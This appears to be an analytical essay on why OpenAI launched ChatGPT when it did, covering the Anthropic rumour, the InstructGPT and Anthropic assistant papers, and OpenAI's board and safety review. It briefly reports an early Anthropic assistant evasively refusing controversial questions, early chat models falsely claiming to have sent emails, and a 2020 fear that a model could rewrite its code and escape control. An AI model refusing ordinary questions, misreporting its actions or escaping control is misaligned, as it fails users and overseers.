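The settings of the interviews matter too. OpenAI produced one of the podcasts, and the other is a show about building products, whose host asked Turley about pace and pricing. The Stratechery interviewer asked whose idea ChatGPT was and what the first weeks were like. None of these questions called for an answer about a competitor. If executives discussed the rumour among themselves and passed down a deadline, Turley may also have known nothing about it or heard it only as gossip.

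The official reasons still deserve to be taken seriously. OpenAI was already asking for feedback on launch day, and Turley's complaint about learning through developers is specific and plausible. Roose's anonymous sources, who had no need to protect the company's image, listed feedback as one of the executives' two reasons. Neither Altman nor Turley denies in his account that the rumour played a part, so their accounts are compatible with what Reuters reported.

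Kahn mentions another possible motive, fundraising, which OpenAI does reject. The company was raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and in January 2023 it announced a deal with Microsoft worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence. Most of the staff expected the chatbot to flop, which supports the denial, because releasing it would have been a strange way to impress investors. But a company in negotiations would especially dislike a smaller rival releasing an impressive chatbot first, so the fundraising may have made the rumour more alarming even if it wasn't itself a reason to launch.

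### Which reasons can explain the date

Most of the reasons in the table explain why OpenAI would release a chatbot at some point, but not why it suddenly gave its staff two weeks to do it. OpenAI had lacked direct contact with users since it began selling access to its models in 2020, so that problem was no more urgent in November 2022 than in September. Wanting to learn what people would do with an open-ended assistant was a reason to launch soon, but it would have been just as good a reason to launch in October or January.

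The rumour is a plausible cause of the sudden deadline. It arrived in mid-November, just before the order, and gave the executives a reason to avoid even a week's delay, which could have made OpenAI second. It also explains why OpenAI used an old model and left out features it knew users would want. If OpenAI had only wanted useful feedback, it might have spent two more weeks on training, as some of the staff considered doing.

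The rumour can't be why OpenAI had a chatbot to release. Turley's volunteers had spent a couple of months on prototypes before the decision, and according to Kahn, a team had started on the chatbot itself in early 2022. In November, OpenAI began the hurried work of turning existing research into a public website.

But two other reasons could have led to a release around 30 November. One is that the specialised chatbots failed. Forbes dates OpenAI's change of course to November, after those chatbots had disappointed, and Turley remembers the group losing patience at about that time. That left a general chatbot as the natural thing to release, and OpenAI had no reason to spend months polishing an experiment it expected to shut down.

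Altman's explanation is a more serious challenge because it accounts for roughly the right launch date without involving a rival. If GPT-4 was due in January and he wanted the public to get used to chat before then, the preview had to come out in November or December. A late December preview would have taught OpenAI little before GPT-4 arrived and kept staff working through the holidays.

Altman's account may be incomplete, for two reasons. He gave it more than two years later, when ChatGPT's success had made his decision look wise, and people in that position tend to remember their decisions as more planned than they were. He also describes a long-running argument with most of the company against him, and something must have settled it in mid-November. He may just have got tired of arguing as the holidays approached, but news that Anthropic was about to launch would have given him a strong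 case to put to the doubters.

The low expectations inside OpenAI are harder to reconcile with the fear of Anthropic, because a company that expected a chatbot to bore the public would have little reason to race to release one first. Part of the explanation is that different people held these views. The doubters were mostly staff and Brockman, while Altman says he expected ChatGPT to do well. Launching was also a precaution that took little work. OpenAI already had the model and a version of the chatbot, so it needed only a few weeks of a small team's time. OpenAI could take ChatGPT down if it flopped. But if OpenAI waited and Anthropic's chatbot was a hit, GPT-4 would look like a reply to a competitor when it came out.

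The accounts make it very likely that OpenAI set the two-week deadline partly because it feared a rival, and likely that the rival was mainly Anthropic. The evidence that it was Anthropic depends on two lines of reporting that may share sources, and nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it on the record. But those reports fit Roose's earlier account and explain the suddenness of the order better than the official reasons do.

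### What OpenAI might have done without the rumour

Even if the rumour hurried OpenAI, ChatGPT might not have come out much later without it. For the reasons he gave Stratechery, Altman could still have pushed the preview through in early or mid-December, a week or two later than the actual release.

If he had lost the argument, or won it a little later, the holidays would have got in the way. On OpenAI's podcast, the host, Andrew Mayne, said that products that miss a certain point in November tend not to appear until about February. One of his guests answered that big technology companies think this way and that OpenAI was more flexible. But the guests had just given the holidays as the reason they released something when they did. A small push in mid-November may therefore have brought the preview out months earlier, by getting it released before the holidays.

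By February, a preview using the old model would have made little sense, because GPT-4 was nearly ready. OpenAI would probably have returned to its earlier plan of launching a chatbot with GPT-4. Accounts differ on when that would have been. Altman remembers January, Roose's sources said early 2023, and Reuters's sources said March. GPT-4 actually came out on 14 March, but Altman says OpenAI spent the six months after ChatGPT's launch turning itself into a proper company and struggling to keep the service running. Without that distraction, the people working on GPT-4 might have finished sooner.

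The first chatbot under the old plan also might not have been a general one. Roose mentions "a few chatbots" to accompany GPT-4, and Turley's group spent that autumn on a meeting bot and a coding tool. OpenAI had already shelved its general chatbot once. But Altman describes the plan as a single chat product, and testers of the specialised tools kept asking for something broader, so a general assistant was the most likely result. If OpenAI had instead started with tools for particular jobs, a general chatbot might have come well after GPT-4.

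Hao's report that the rumour was wrong about the timing can support either side. Perhaps OpenAI's executives were so sensitive about Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI, that an unconfirmed rumour was enough to change their plans. In that case, ChatGPT might have launched later if Anthropic had not existed. Or perhaps Altman already wanted to launch and needed only an excuse, in which case a rumour about almost any competitor could have had the same effect.

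## What the technical record says about how early a chatbot was possible

OpenAI could put a chatbot online in about two weeks in November 2022 only because it already had a trained model and a chat version of it. Papers and release notes from 2020 to 2023 show roughly when it built each one, and so how much earlier it could have launched. They also show that the people who left with the Amodeis built a chat assistant within a year. OpenAI might have had one sooner if that group had stayed, which counts against the idea that the Amodeis would have delayed ChatGPT.

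### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper found that a large enough model could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user types in, with no further training. Anyone who wanted a conversation had to type the beginning of one and let GPT-3 continue it. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that these early models needed a very good prompt with examples in it.

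OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. With the help of 40 contractors, they trained GPT-3 in the three steps that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. First, they trained it to imitate written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Then they trained a reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with about 31,000 prompts, which needed no new human labels.

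On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had helpful examples in its prompt. The larger InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied.

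So OpenAI could make GPT-3, which it had owned since 2020, far more usable without making it bigger, using some tens of thousands of prompts and a few dozen contractors. Before the paper came out, customers were already using early InstructGPT models, trained only on written examples, and could type to them directly on a test page called the Playground. But only 8.4% of the prompts in OpenAI's sample were chat, while nearly half asked the model to write something. OpenAI therefore had little reason, from its own data, to think that conversation was the main thing people wanted.

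GPT-3.5 followed in early 2022. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding all its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. OpenAI called GPT-3.5 the first "test run" of the new system. The rebuilding therefore began around March 2021, soon after the Amodeis left.

Schulman's team was meanwhile developing a chatbot from a different starting point, WebGPT, which it had built to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The team found that people always want to ask a follow-up question, so it decided to make the next version conversational. It built that version on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022.

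### What Anthropic's assistants could do

Anthropic had a chat assistant by December 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model with 52 billion parameters that was given a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. The model then answered users in the same manner. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much concern for how it would score on tests. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour.

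Users could ask this assistant for help with any task that involved text. It showed them two answers and they picked the better one, which gave Anthropic data for further training. The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and wrote that they were "not claiming to have achieved this goal", but it was recognisably the kind of product that OpenAI would launch a year later.

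Four months later Anthropic had trained such an assistant with human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid crowdworkers talked to the model and chose between its answers. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so that the model could be trained to avoid them. In the last phase, about five weeks long, the researchers retrained the assistant about once a week on the newest conversations and had the workers talk to the new version.

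Anthropic was then working on much the same problem as OpenAI, with some differences in method:

| | InstructGPT, March 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Format | Mostly single written instructions | Conversations |
| Human data | Written answers and rankings | About 162,000 choices between two answers |
| Separate training against harmful answers | No | Yes |
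| Who used it | OpenAI's customers | Paid crowdworkers |

Anthropic hired professional writers to write an ideal assistant's side of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the model's answers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because nobody in the comparison was trying to trick the model and the tasks may not have resembled real ones. The workers weren't checking facts closely, and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. About 20 people produced most of the data, so the system may do much worse with a million new users.

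In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a more serious weakness in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had caused this by rewarding evasive answers to objectionable requests. Anthropic also had a version trained only to be helpful, but people could get harmful answers from it far more easily.

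The new paper's remedy was to have a model do much of the supervision. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, and the model used them to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic trained the model on the revised answers, then had a model judge which of two answers fitted the principles better and used those judgements in place of human labels for harm. The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of dodging the question as the old one had.

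Anthropic's essay dates the first Claude to the spring of 2022, and the April paper presumably describes that system or a closely related one. By then it was good enough for a small public trial. It is much less clear whether it was good enough for a launch on ChatGPT's scale. Its evasiveness would have been a good product reason to wait, in addition to the fear of a race.

### The case for an earlier launch

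Anthropic's founders had done a large share of the work that ChatGPT depended on. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish were among his co-authors. Jared Kaplan led the January 2020 paper on scaling laws with McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei.

Dario and Brown had also helped invent RLHF. In an interview with Manke for the University of California, Schulman traced ChatGPT's training back to a paper that Dario and Brown wrote with Paul Christiano, the first author, who was then new to OpenAI's safety team. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI's safety team later applied it to summarising text.

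These people founded Anthropic in January 2021 and described a working chat assistant that December, though they first had to raise money, hire staff and train their own language model. At OpenAI they would have started with GPT-3, a team of contractors and Microsoft's computers. If setting up a company delayed them by even three or four months, OpenAI could have had a similar assistant by the late summer of 2021 and a version trained on human feedback around the end of that year.

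Askell and colleagues also used open-ended dialogue from the start, while OpenAI's main effort in reinforcement learning went into models that follow instructions, because it was selling those models. If both groups had been in one company, somebody senior would have been asking for a chat assistant a year before Schulman's team had one based on GPT-3.5.

If Dario had stayed as vice president of research, he might have pressed OpenAI to start training GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 sooner. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when many colleagues doubted the idea and some preferred to go more gradually. But he could have sped up the work only so much, because OpenAI was waiting partly for a machine that it and Microsoft still had to design and build.

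The argument applies fully only to the wide version of the stay scenario. Daniela did not co-write Anthropic's assistant papers, and Dario is one of more than 20 authors on each. In the narrow version, he would have helped OpenAI decide what to work on, which may have mattered a lot, but he wouldn't have built the assistant himself.

### OpenAI had the parts without them

Still, the departures don't seem to have delayed OpenAI much. It finished InstructGPT after the group had gone, although Christiano and Amanda Askell, who went to Anthropic, had both contributed to the paper before leaving. OpenAI also kept learning from its former colleagues' published work. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues took the goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" model from Anthropic's first assistant paper.

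By early 2022, OpenAI had GPT-3.5, a tested training method and a team that wanted to build a chatbot, but it didn't launch one until late November. Schulman told Patel that his team had let friends and family use the chatbot for a while and was thinking about a public release. Then, he said, GPT-4 finished training in August, colleagues saw what it could do, and "people forgot about chat for a little while". Little in his account suggests that missing technique caused the delay.

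The testers hadn't made much of a case for it either. Schulman told Manke that there were 30 or 40 of them and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Brockman also remembers them as unenthusiastic.

Schulman also thinks that others could have come close to ChatGPT with what OpenAI had already made available. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, and he thinks that adding a chat window to it would have got "decently close". An outside company that could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have come close too, but only with several rounds of people correcting the model's answers.

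The chat team was still improving its model in 2022, not just waiting for permission to release it. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and the team had to teach the model what it couldn't do, which took about 30 examples. The team also combined the chat data with the instruction data to get the strengths of both. Schulman believes ChatGPT caught on partly because it made things up slightly less than earlier models and was easier to use. A chatbot released in the spring would have lacked some of these improvements and might have flopped, as most of OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to do.

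But lack of interest looks like the larger obstacle, and that partly supports the argument for an earlier launch. If OpenAI had too little interest in chat, the people who left could have supplied it. However, they were interested in chat as a way to do research. They called their assistant a "laboratory for alignment" and used it to study how to make models behave well. If they had stayed, OpenAI would very likely have had a good chatbot earlier, but it might have kept it unreleased, as Anthropic did.

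### The earliest date and the GPT-4 date

Technically, OpenAI could plausibly have launched a chatbot of roughly ChatGPT's quality as early as the spring of 2022. It had GPT-3.5 by then and had described its training method in March, and Anthropic's weekly retraining shows that a team could noticeably improve an assistant in five weeks. To launch in April or May, six or seven months before the actual release, OpenAI would have had to decide to build a chat product almost as soon as GPT-3.5 was ready.

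A weaker chatbot on GPT-3 was possible before that, perhaps around the end of 2021 if Anthropic's founders had stayed. Anthropic's assistant had fewer than a third of GPT-3's parameters, so GPT-3 was large enough. But Altman has said that OpenAI didn't think its early models were good enough for a chatbot, and Schulman's team was excited about GPT-3.5 partly because it could help with programming. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman has since said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, but OpenAI wouldn't have had that hindsight even if the Amodeis had stayed.

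The plan to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 marks the other end of the range. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision, and released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. It could hardly have gone much faster at the start. Schulman remembers the first versions as sometimes amazing, sometimes "pretty unhinged", and clearly not ready for the public.

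A first chatbot built on GPT-4 would have been much better than one built on GPT-3.5, though it might not have felt entirely different at first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and API users, raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation.

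March 2023 isn't a firm date for that launch, however. OpenAI used lessons and data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 more reliable, and without the November preview it would have had to find these elsewhere or go without. Computing power was also short. At first, OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on use, and to developers admitted from a waiting list. A first chatbot built on GPT-4 might have opened to a limited group and reached the general public later.

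OpenAI had even looked into waiting longer. It worried that GPT-4 would set off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards, and gave this as one reason for the six months of work. It asked forecasters with good track records how changes to the release would affect that risk. They predicted that a quieter announcement would reduce it, as would a further six months' delay, which would have moved the release to September 2023. OpenAI didn't wait. It said it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement can achieve little when the public gets easy access to something new.

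## Whether the Amodeis could have stopped or slowed a launch from inside

OpenAI had a usable chatbot for much of 2022, so a senior person who wanted to keep it private could have delayed the launch if colleagues had listened. In a similar situation in June 2020, when both Amodeis held senior posts, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers through its API over the objections of Dario's side of the company.

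### The GPT-3 dispute of 2020

Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that after GPT-2, Dario argued for scaling up the language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately. A bigger lead over other developers would give OpenAI more time to work on safety before anyone sold a powerful model. In the chapter "Gods and Demons", Hao sums up his view as accelerating AI development while "throttling AI adoption". He would probably have opposed a free chatbot for the general public at first.

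The API disrupted this plan by giving customers access to GPT-3 within weeks of the paper describing it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*, the safety staff thought the product especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing computer code. They feared that such a program might rewrite its own code and escape human control, but OpenAI released the API anyway.

That fear was far ahead of anything GPT-3 could do. By 2022, colleagues who had heard the warning had seen two years of API use without such a disaster, and they would have been harder to alarm a second time. Looking back on those two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

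OpenAI's public reasons for the API were mostly practical. It said that selling access would help pay for research, that most firms couldn't run such large models themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept the model on its own computers. It didn't mention a competitor, and neither does SuperSummary's account of the dispute, though a chapter summary leaves a lot out. If anyone was thinking about rivals, it was Dario, whose case for waiting depended on OpenAI being well ahead of them. A rumour in November 2022 that another company was about to launch would have weakened that case. In the wide version of the stay scenario, with no Anthropic, OpenAI's lead would have looked safer, which would have strengthened it.

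OpenAI attached conditions to the API. Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020) reprints the terms, under which OpenAI released the API in private beta and would end access for obviously harmful uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. When Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, criticised GPT-3 that summer, Altman replied that concern about bias and safety was "a big part of why we're starting off with a beta", as Synced (2020) reported. He added that OpenAI reviewed customers' apps before they went live. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in late 2021, after the siblings had left, but said it would keep reviewing applications.

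Dario's group wanted conditions like these and may have won some of them. But a small beta also suited a company with an expensive model and little experience with customers, and the published accounts don't credit the group with it. After the launch, the safety team kept asking for tighter controls and was "largely overruled", according to SuperSummary. The 2020 dispute is therefore decent evidence that the Amodeis could influence the terms of a release, but poor evidence that they could influence its date.

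Hao reports that the people who lost the argument over GPT-3 complained that Altman had made deployment a foregone conclusion while letting them believe they could still affect it. They were angry enough to leave the company, so their account may be unfair to Altman, who may have listened and disagreed. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it had no customers waiting for that model, and Altman was only just starting to work there full time.

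### What Dario controlled

OpenAI gave Dario, its vice president of research, 50% to 60% of all its computing power for GPT-3, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). But he did not control when to release models or how to deploy them, among other things, according to the same profile. "Many of those things," he told the interviewer, "are not things that you control just by training the models."

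Dario Amodei's own description is about as direct an answer as the record offers. He isn't neutral, since as head of Anthropic he doesn't want to share the blame for OpenAI's releases. But the outcome of the API dispute fits his description. Jack Clark, who left with him, told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to persuade other people and only half working.

Dario's promotion came with a condition that could have limited how he opposed a launch. To Vima (2026) republished a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, who describe an email that Altman sent to the board in November 2019. Altman wrote that Dario, as vice president of research, would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on." A chatbot that Altman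 wanted and Dario thought premature would have been such a project. Dario could still have raised a safety concern, but if he had campaigned against the launch for long, Altman could have cited the agreement.

The siblings did win one fight, over whether Brockman could work on the language models. Daniela, who was co-leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford, refused to let him join, and when Altman pressed her, she threatened to step down as its head. Altman asked her to stay, and he and Brockman reluctantly agreed that Brockman would keep off the project.

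The episode shows that Altman would give way to avoid losing an Amodei. But that dispute was over who worked on a project, and conceding it did the company little harm. Keeping a product off the market would have done more, and neither sibling is known to have made the same threat over the GPT-3 API, which they cared about a great deal. They left six months after the API launched.

### Who could say no in November 2022

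In insiders' accounts of ChatGPT's launch, Altman made the decision and the staff carried it out. Brockman, the president, doubted that the chatbot would succeed but did not block it. Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, ran the research and product staff who had to deliver it. Either could presumably have made it very difficult to launch in two weeks, but there is no sign that either tried. The closest thing to a final review came the night before, when Sutskever asked the chatbot ten questions. His verdict was mixed, and the launch went ahead as planned.

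Murati's experience is a fair guide to what Dario's might have been, because she took over many of his responsibilities. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a log of the trial over Musk's lawsuit, report her testimony that Altman undermined her ability to do her job and set executives against one another. She also said that he told people what they wanted to hear. Dario had made much the same complaint two years before ChatGPT, which suggests that senior technical posts at OpenAI carried less authority than their titles implied.

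OpenAI and Microsoft had also set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release, according to Local News Matters (2026). Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in late 2021, testified that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, so they were presumably looser when ChatGPT launched than they were later. It isn't clear whether the safety board ever reviewed ChatGPT.

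Three later episodes suggest that a determined executive could get around it:

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the body had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by Hagey.
- Microsoft released a version of an OpenAI model without the body's approval, Toner testified.
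- Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go before the body. She testified that this was false, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*.

All three accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman or were giving evidence in a case against him. They also concern later and mostly stronger models. Still, if people could bypass the review for GPT-4 and its successors, it is hard to imagine the review stopping a chat interface for GPT-3.5.

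The review might have been tougher if the Amodeis had stayed. Daniela was vice president of safety and policy when she left, and would have been an obvious choice to design the review or take part in it. Brockman once accused her, in a written peer review, of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. She rebutted this point by point, but a loose safety review would benefit from someone who insists on process.

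### The directors who learned from Twitter

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss Altman. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of the launch and, as Fortune quoted her, "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

In her sworn deposition for Musk's trial, she added that she had found out from screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. (Local News Matters reports that she was talking about "ChatGPT-4", but Robertson and colleagues, covering the same deposition, report that it was ChatGPT.) Shivon Zilis told the court that the launch was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. A third director, Tasha McCauley, also testified about Altman misleading the board, and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists his silence about the decision to launch ChatGPT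 among the complaints.

Zilis said the "entire board" was extremely concerned, which can't be literally true, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors and knew about the launch. The outside directors were the ones left out. They may well have known that OpenAI was planning a chatbot with GPT-4, but they complain that nobody told them about this one. That claim is among the better-established facts in the story. Three of them agree on it, two of those under oath about their own knowledge, and it fits a launch so quiet that some of OpenAI's own safety staff missed it.

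It also means the board, as it worked in 2022, was no obstacle to the launch, because directors couldn't object to a product they didn't know about.

The outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, but the Amodeis could have told them beforehand. Hao reports that in 2020 Dario and others took their concerns about Altman to individual directors. The Amodeis also had a more direct route to the board through Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who was a director while she worked at OpenAI. If she had not helped found a rival, he might still have been a director in November 2022. If both Amodeis had known about the launch and opposed it, it is hard to imagine that the outside directors would not have heard about it in advance.

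It is less certain how the directors would have responded to a warning. Zilis described a concern about the lack of communication, and a courteous email from Altman might have satisfied most of them. But she also testified that people at OpenAI had many discussions about how to avoid setting off an arms race, according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial* (2026). Dario said he had the same worry about releasing Claude, so at least one director would have understood the argument at once. The board could have delayed the launch by a few weeks just by asking for a briefing first, without a vote against it.

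An outright veto was much less likely. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board had any meaningful oversight of the company. Even when the directors used their greatest power and dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023, he was back by the following Tuesday.

### Why a cautious reviewer might have approved it

If Dario or Daniela had been asked to review the launch, they would have had few obvious grounds to object. Developers had been using GPT-3.5 for months, and OpenAI had further trained the chat version to give answers that people rated highly, so it was probably better behaved than the models already on sale. OpenAI expected few users and could switch the service off. According to Willison, staff called it a "low-key research preview" so often that the phrase ended up on laptop stickers.

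Safety reviewers mostly look at what a new model can do that earlier ones couldn't, and ChatGPT added little. The rush of investment and the alarm at Google that followed the launch came from its popularity. A reviewer would have had to predict that popularity, which nearly everyone at OpenAI failed to do. The Amodeis might have done better, since some of Anthropic's staff foresaw that a good chatbot could set off a race. But those staff were looking at Claude, and OpenAI's testers had been unenthusiastic about OpenAI's chatbot.

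The Amodeis could have raised one objection that didn't depend on a forecast. In 2020 Altman had defended the GPT-3 API on the grounds that OpenAI reviewed each app before it went live and did not yet have a service for billions of people. ChatGPT was OpenAI's own app, and anyone could sign up. Someone who had argued over the 2020 conditions would have been well placed to ask who had reviewed it. That question would naturally have led to a round of testing or a cap on the number of users, and either would have been a reasonable concession to get the siblings' agreement.

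A cap would not have counted as a delay if anyone could still have signed up on 30 November. A launch on the same date with more conditions is the outcome that the 2020 precedent most suggests.

### How much resistance they could have offered

The case for a delay is stronger than that precedent alone suggests, because ChatGPT came out of research. John Schulman's team had built it, and if Dario had still been vice president of research, the team would probably have reported to him or to somebody under him. OpenAI's commercial side had needed only a finished model for GPT-3, but for ChatGPT, Altman needed researchers to drop other work and prepare a release in about two weeks. Their boss could have truthfully told him that they were busy with GPT-4, without having to argue about existential risk.

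He would also have had far more than two weeks to make his case. The hurried decision in mid-November left outsiders no time to object, but the chatbot had existed for months, and friends and family were trying it. A head of research who disliked the idea of a public version could have said so in the spring, or asked for a rule that no chatbot be released before a set of tests. If Altman had agreed to such a rule when it seemed to have no downside, it might still have bound OpenAI in November.

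Even if Dario Amodei couldn't have blocked the launch, a request for two or three more weeks of testing could have pushed it into the new year, because the holidays were so near. A short postponement is much easier to get than a ban, especially when colleagues are already wondering whether the model needs more training.

Altman, however, was willing to overrule people. He told Stratechery that he had overruled staff who thought GPT-3.5 was too weak for a chatbot. A warning from Dario Amodei, a vice president, that the chatbot was unsafe or would start a race would have carried more weight than their objections. But Altman had heard similar warnings from him in 2020 and had gone ahead anyway.

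OpenAI also had other supporters of caution in 2022. Hao writes that a growing interest in AI safety soon "restocked" the company's safety group after the departures, but those people didn't stop ChatGPT. The Amodeis would have added rank and the threat of a damaging exit while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over billions of dollars. That threat would have carried some weight, but a person can use it only once or twice, and a modest preview of an old model would have been an odd thing to use it on with GPT-4 due within months. Dario might sensibly have let ChatGPT launch and saved his influence for the more capable model.

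### Staying without power, or leaving later

All of this assumes that Dario would still have had his authority in November 2022, which the quarrels of 2020 make doubtful. Hagey and Jin report that in late 2020 Altman visited Dario at home and tried to talk him out of leaving. Dario insisted on reporting to the board instead of Altman, and he ruled out working with Brockman. He left, so Altman evidently did not meet those terms.

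If Altman had agreed to these terms, the Amodeis would have had a real way to slow a launch from inside. An executive who reports to the directors can tell them about a planned launch as part of his job, and Altman could no longer have settled the matter alone. But a promise might not have been enough. In 2018 Dario had agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He soon learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job, which Dario felt conflicted with the promise made to him. An arrangement made in December 2020 would have had to last almost two years, through OpenAI's turn towards products, whether or not Brockman stayed.

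If Dario had instead given in and stayed on Altman's terms, he would have been a vice president who had threatened to leave and backed down. Altman had already accused both siblings of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. It would have been natural for Altman to move language models or products to people he trusted more. GPT-3.5 and the chatbot could then have gone ahead under Murati or Brockman, while Dario worked on safety research and learned the launch date at the same time as everyone else.

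The Amodeis might also have stayed for another year and then left. One of those who did leave, quoted by Hao, said "we're on a clock" because each generation of models cost more to train and a new company would find it harder to catch up. The pressure to leave would have grown in 2021. If the Amodeis had left at the end of that year, they would have been gone well before ChatGPT, and their new company would have had very little time to build a rival. Anthropic needed most of 2021 to produce its first chat assistant and more than a year to train Claude. A company founded in January 2022 would probably have had only an early prototype that November, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fear it.

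Given relations between the two sides in 2020, Dario seems at least as likely to have lost influence or left by November 2022 as to have still been powerful then. If he had kept his authority, he could probably have secured extra conditions on the launch and would have had a fair chance of delaying it by a few weeks. To hold the chatbot back for long against Altman's wishes, he would have needed the board's support, and the board would have needed a better reason than a preview of GPT-3.5 gave it.

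## Whether another rival would have prompted the launch

Without Anthropic, OpenAI's executives couldn't have heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. They might have heard something similar about another company, though. Roose's sources, the earliest to describe the decision, spoke of "rival companies" in the plural, and several companies had shown or released relevant systems that year:

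| System | Developer | Date in 2022 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | 5 August | Any adult in the United States |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | August | Anyone, as a free download |
| LaMDA, in the AI Test Kitchen app | Google | 25 August | Small groups of Americans, on request |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies | September | Anyone who registered |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | 22 September | Paid study participants |
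| Galactica | Meta | 15 November | Anyone, until Meta withdrew it after three days |

Stable Diffusion makes pictures and Galactica was a tool for scientists, so neither competed directly with a chatbot. But both gave OpenAI an idea of how the public might receive one.

### What OpenAI could see by November

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online nearly four months before ChatGPT launched. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the internet. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the demo collected 70,000 conversations in a few days, and people who gave feedback flagged only 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate. The bot still got bad press, including Meyer's (2022) *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, which reported that it became offensive almost as soon as Meta opened it.

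Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's chatbot, BlenderBot, was boring "because it was made safe" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, 2023). For instance, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion.

OpenAI didn't hurry to launch a chatbot when Meta released BlenderBot in August 2022, which suggests it wasn't driven simply by fear of coming second. Roose reports, in a column reprinted in Khaleej Times, that BlenderBot's failure made some OpenAI employees doubt that ChatGPT would succeed.

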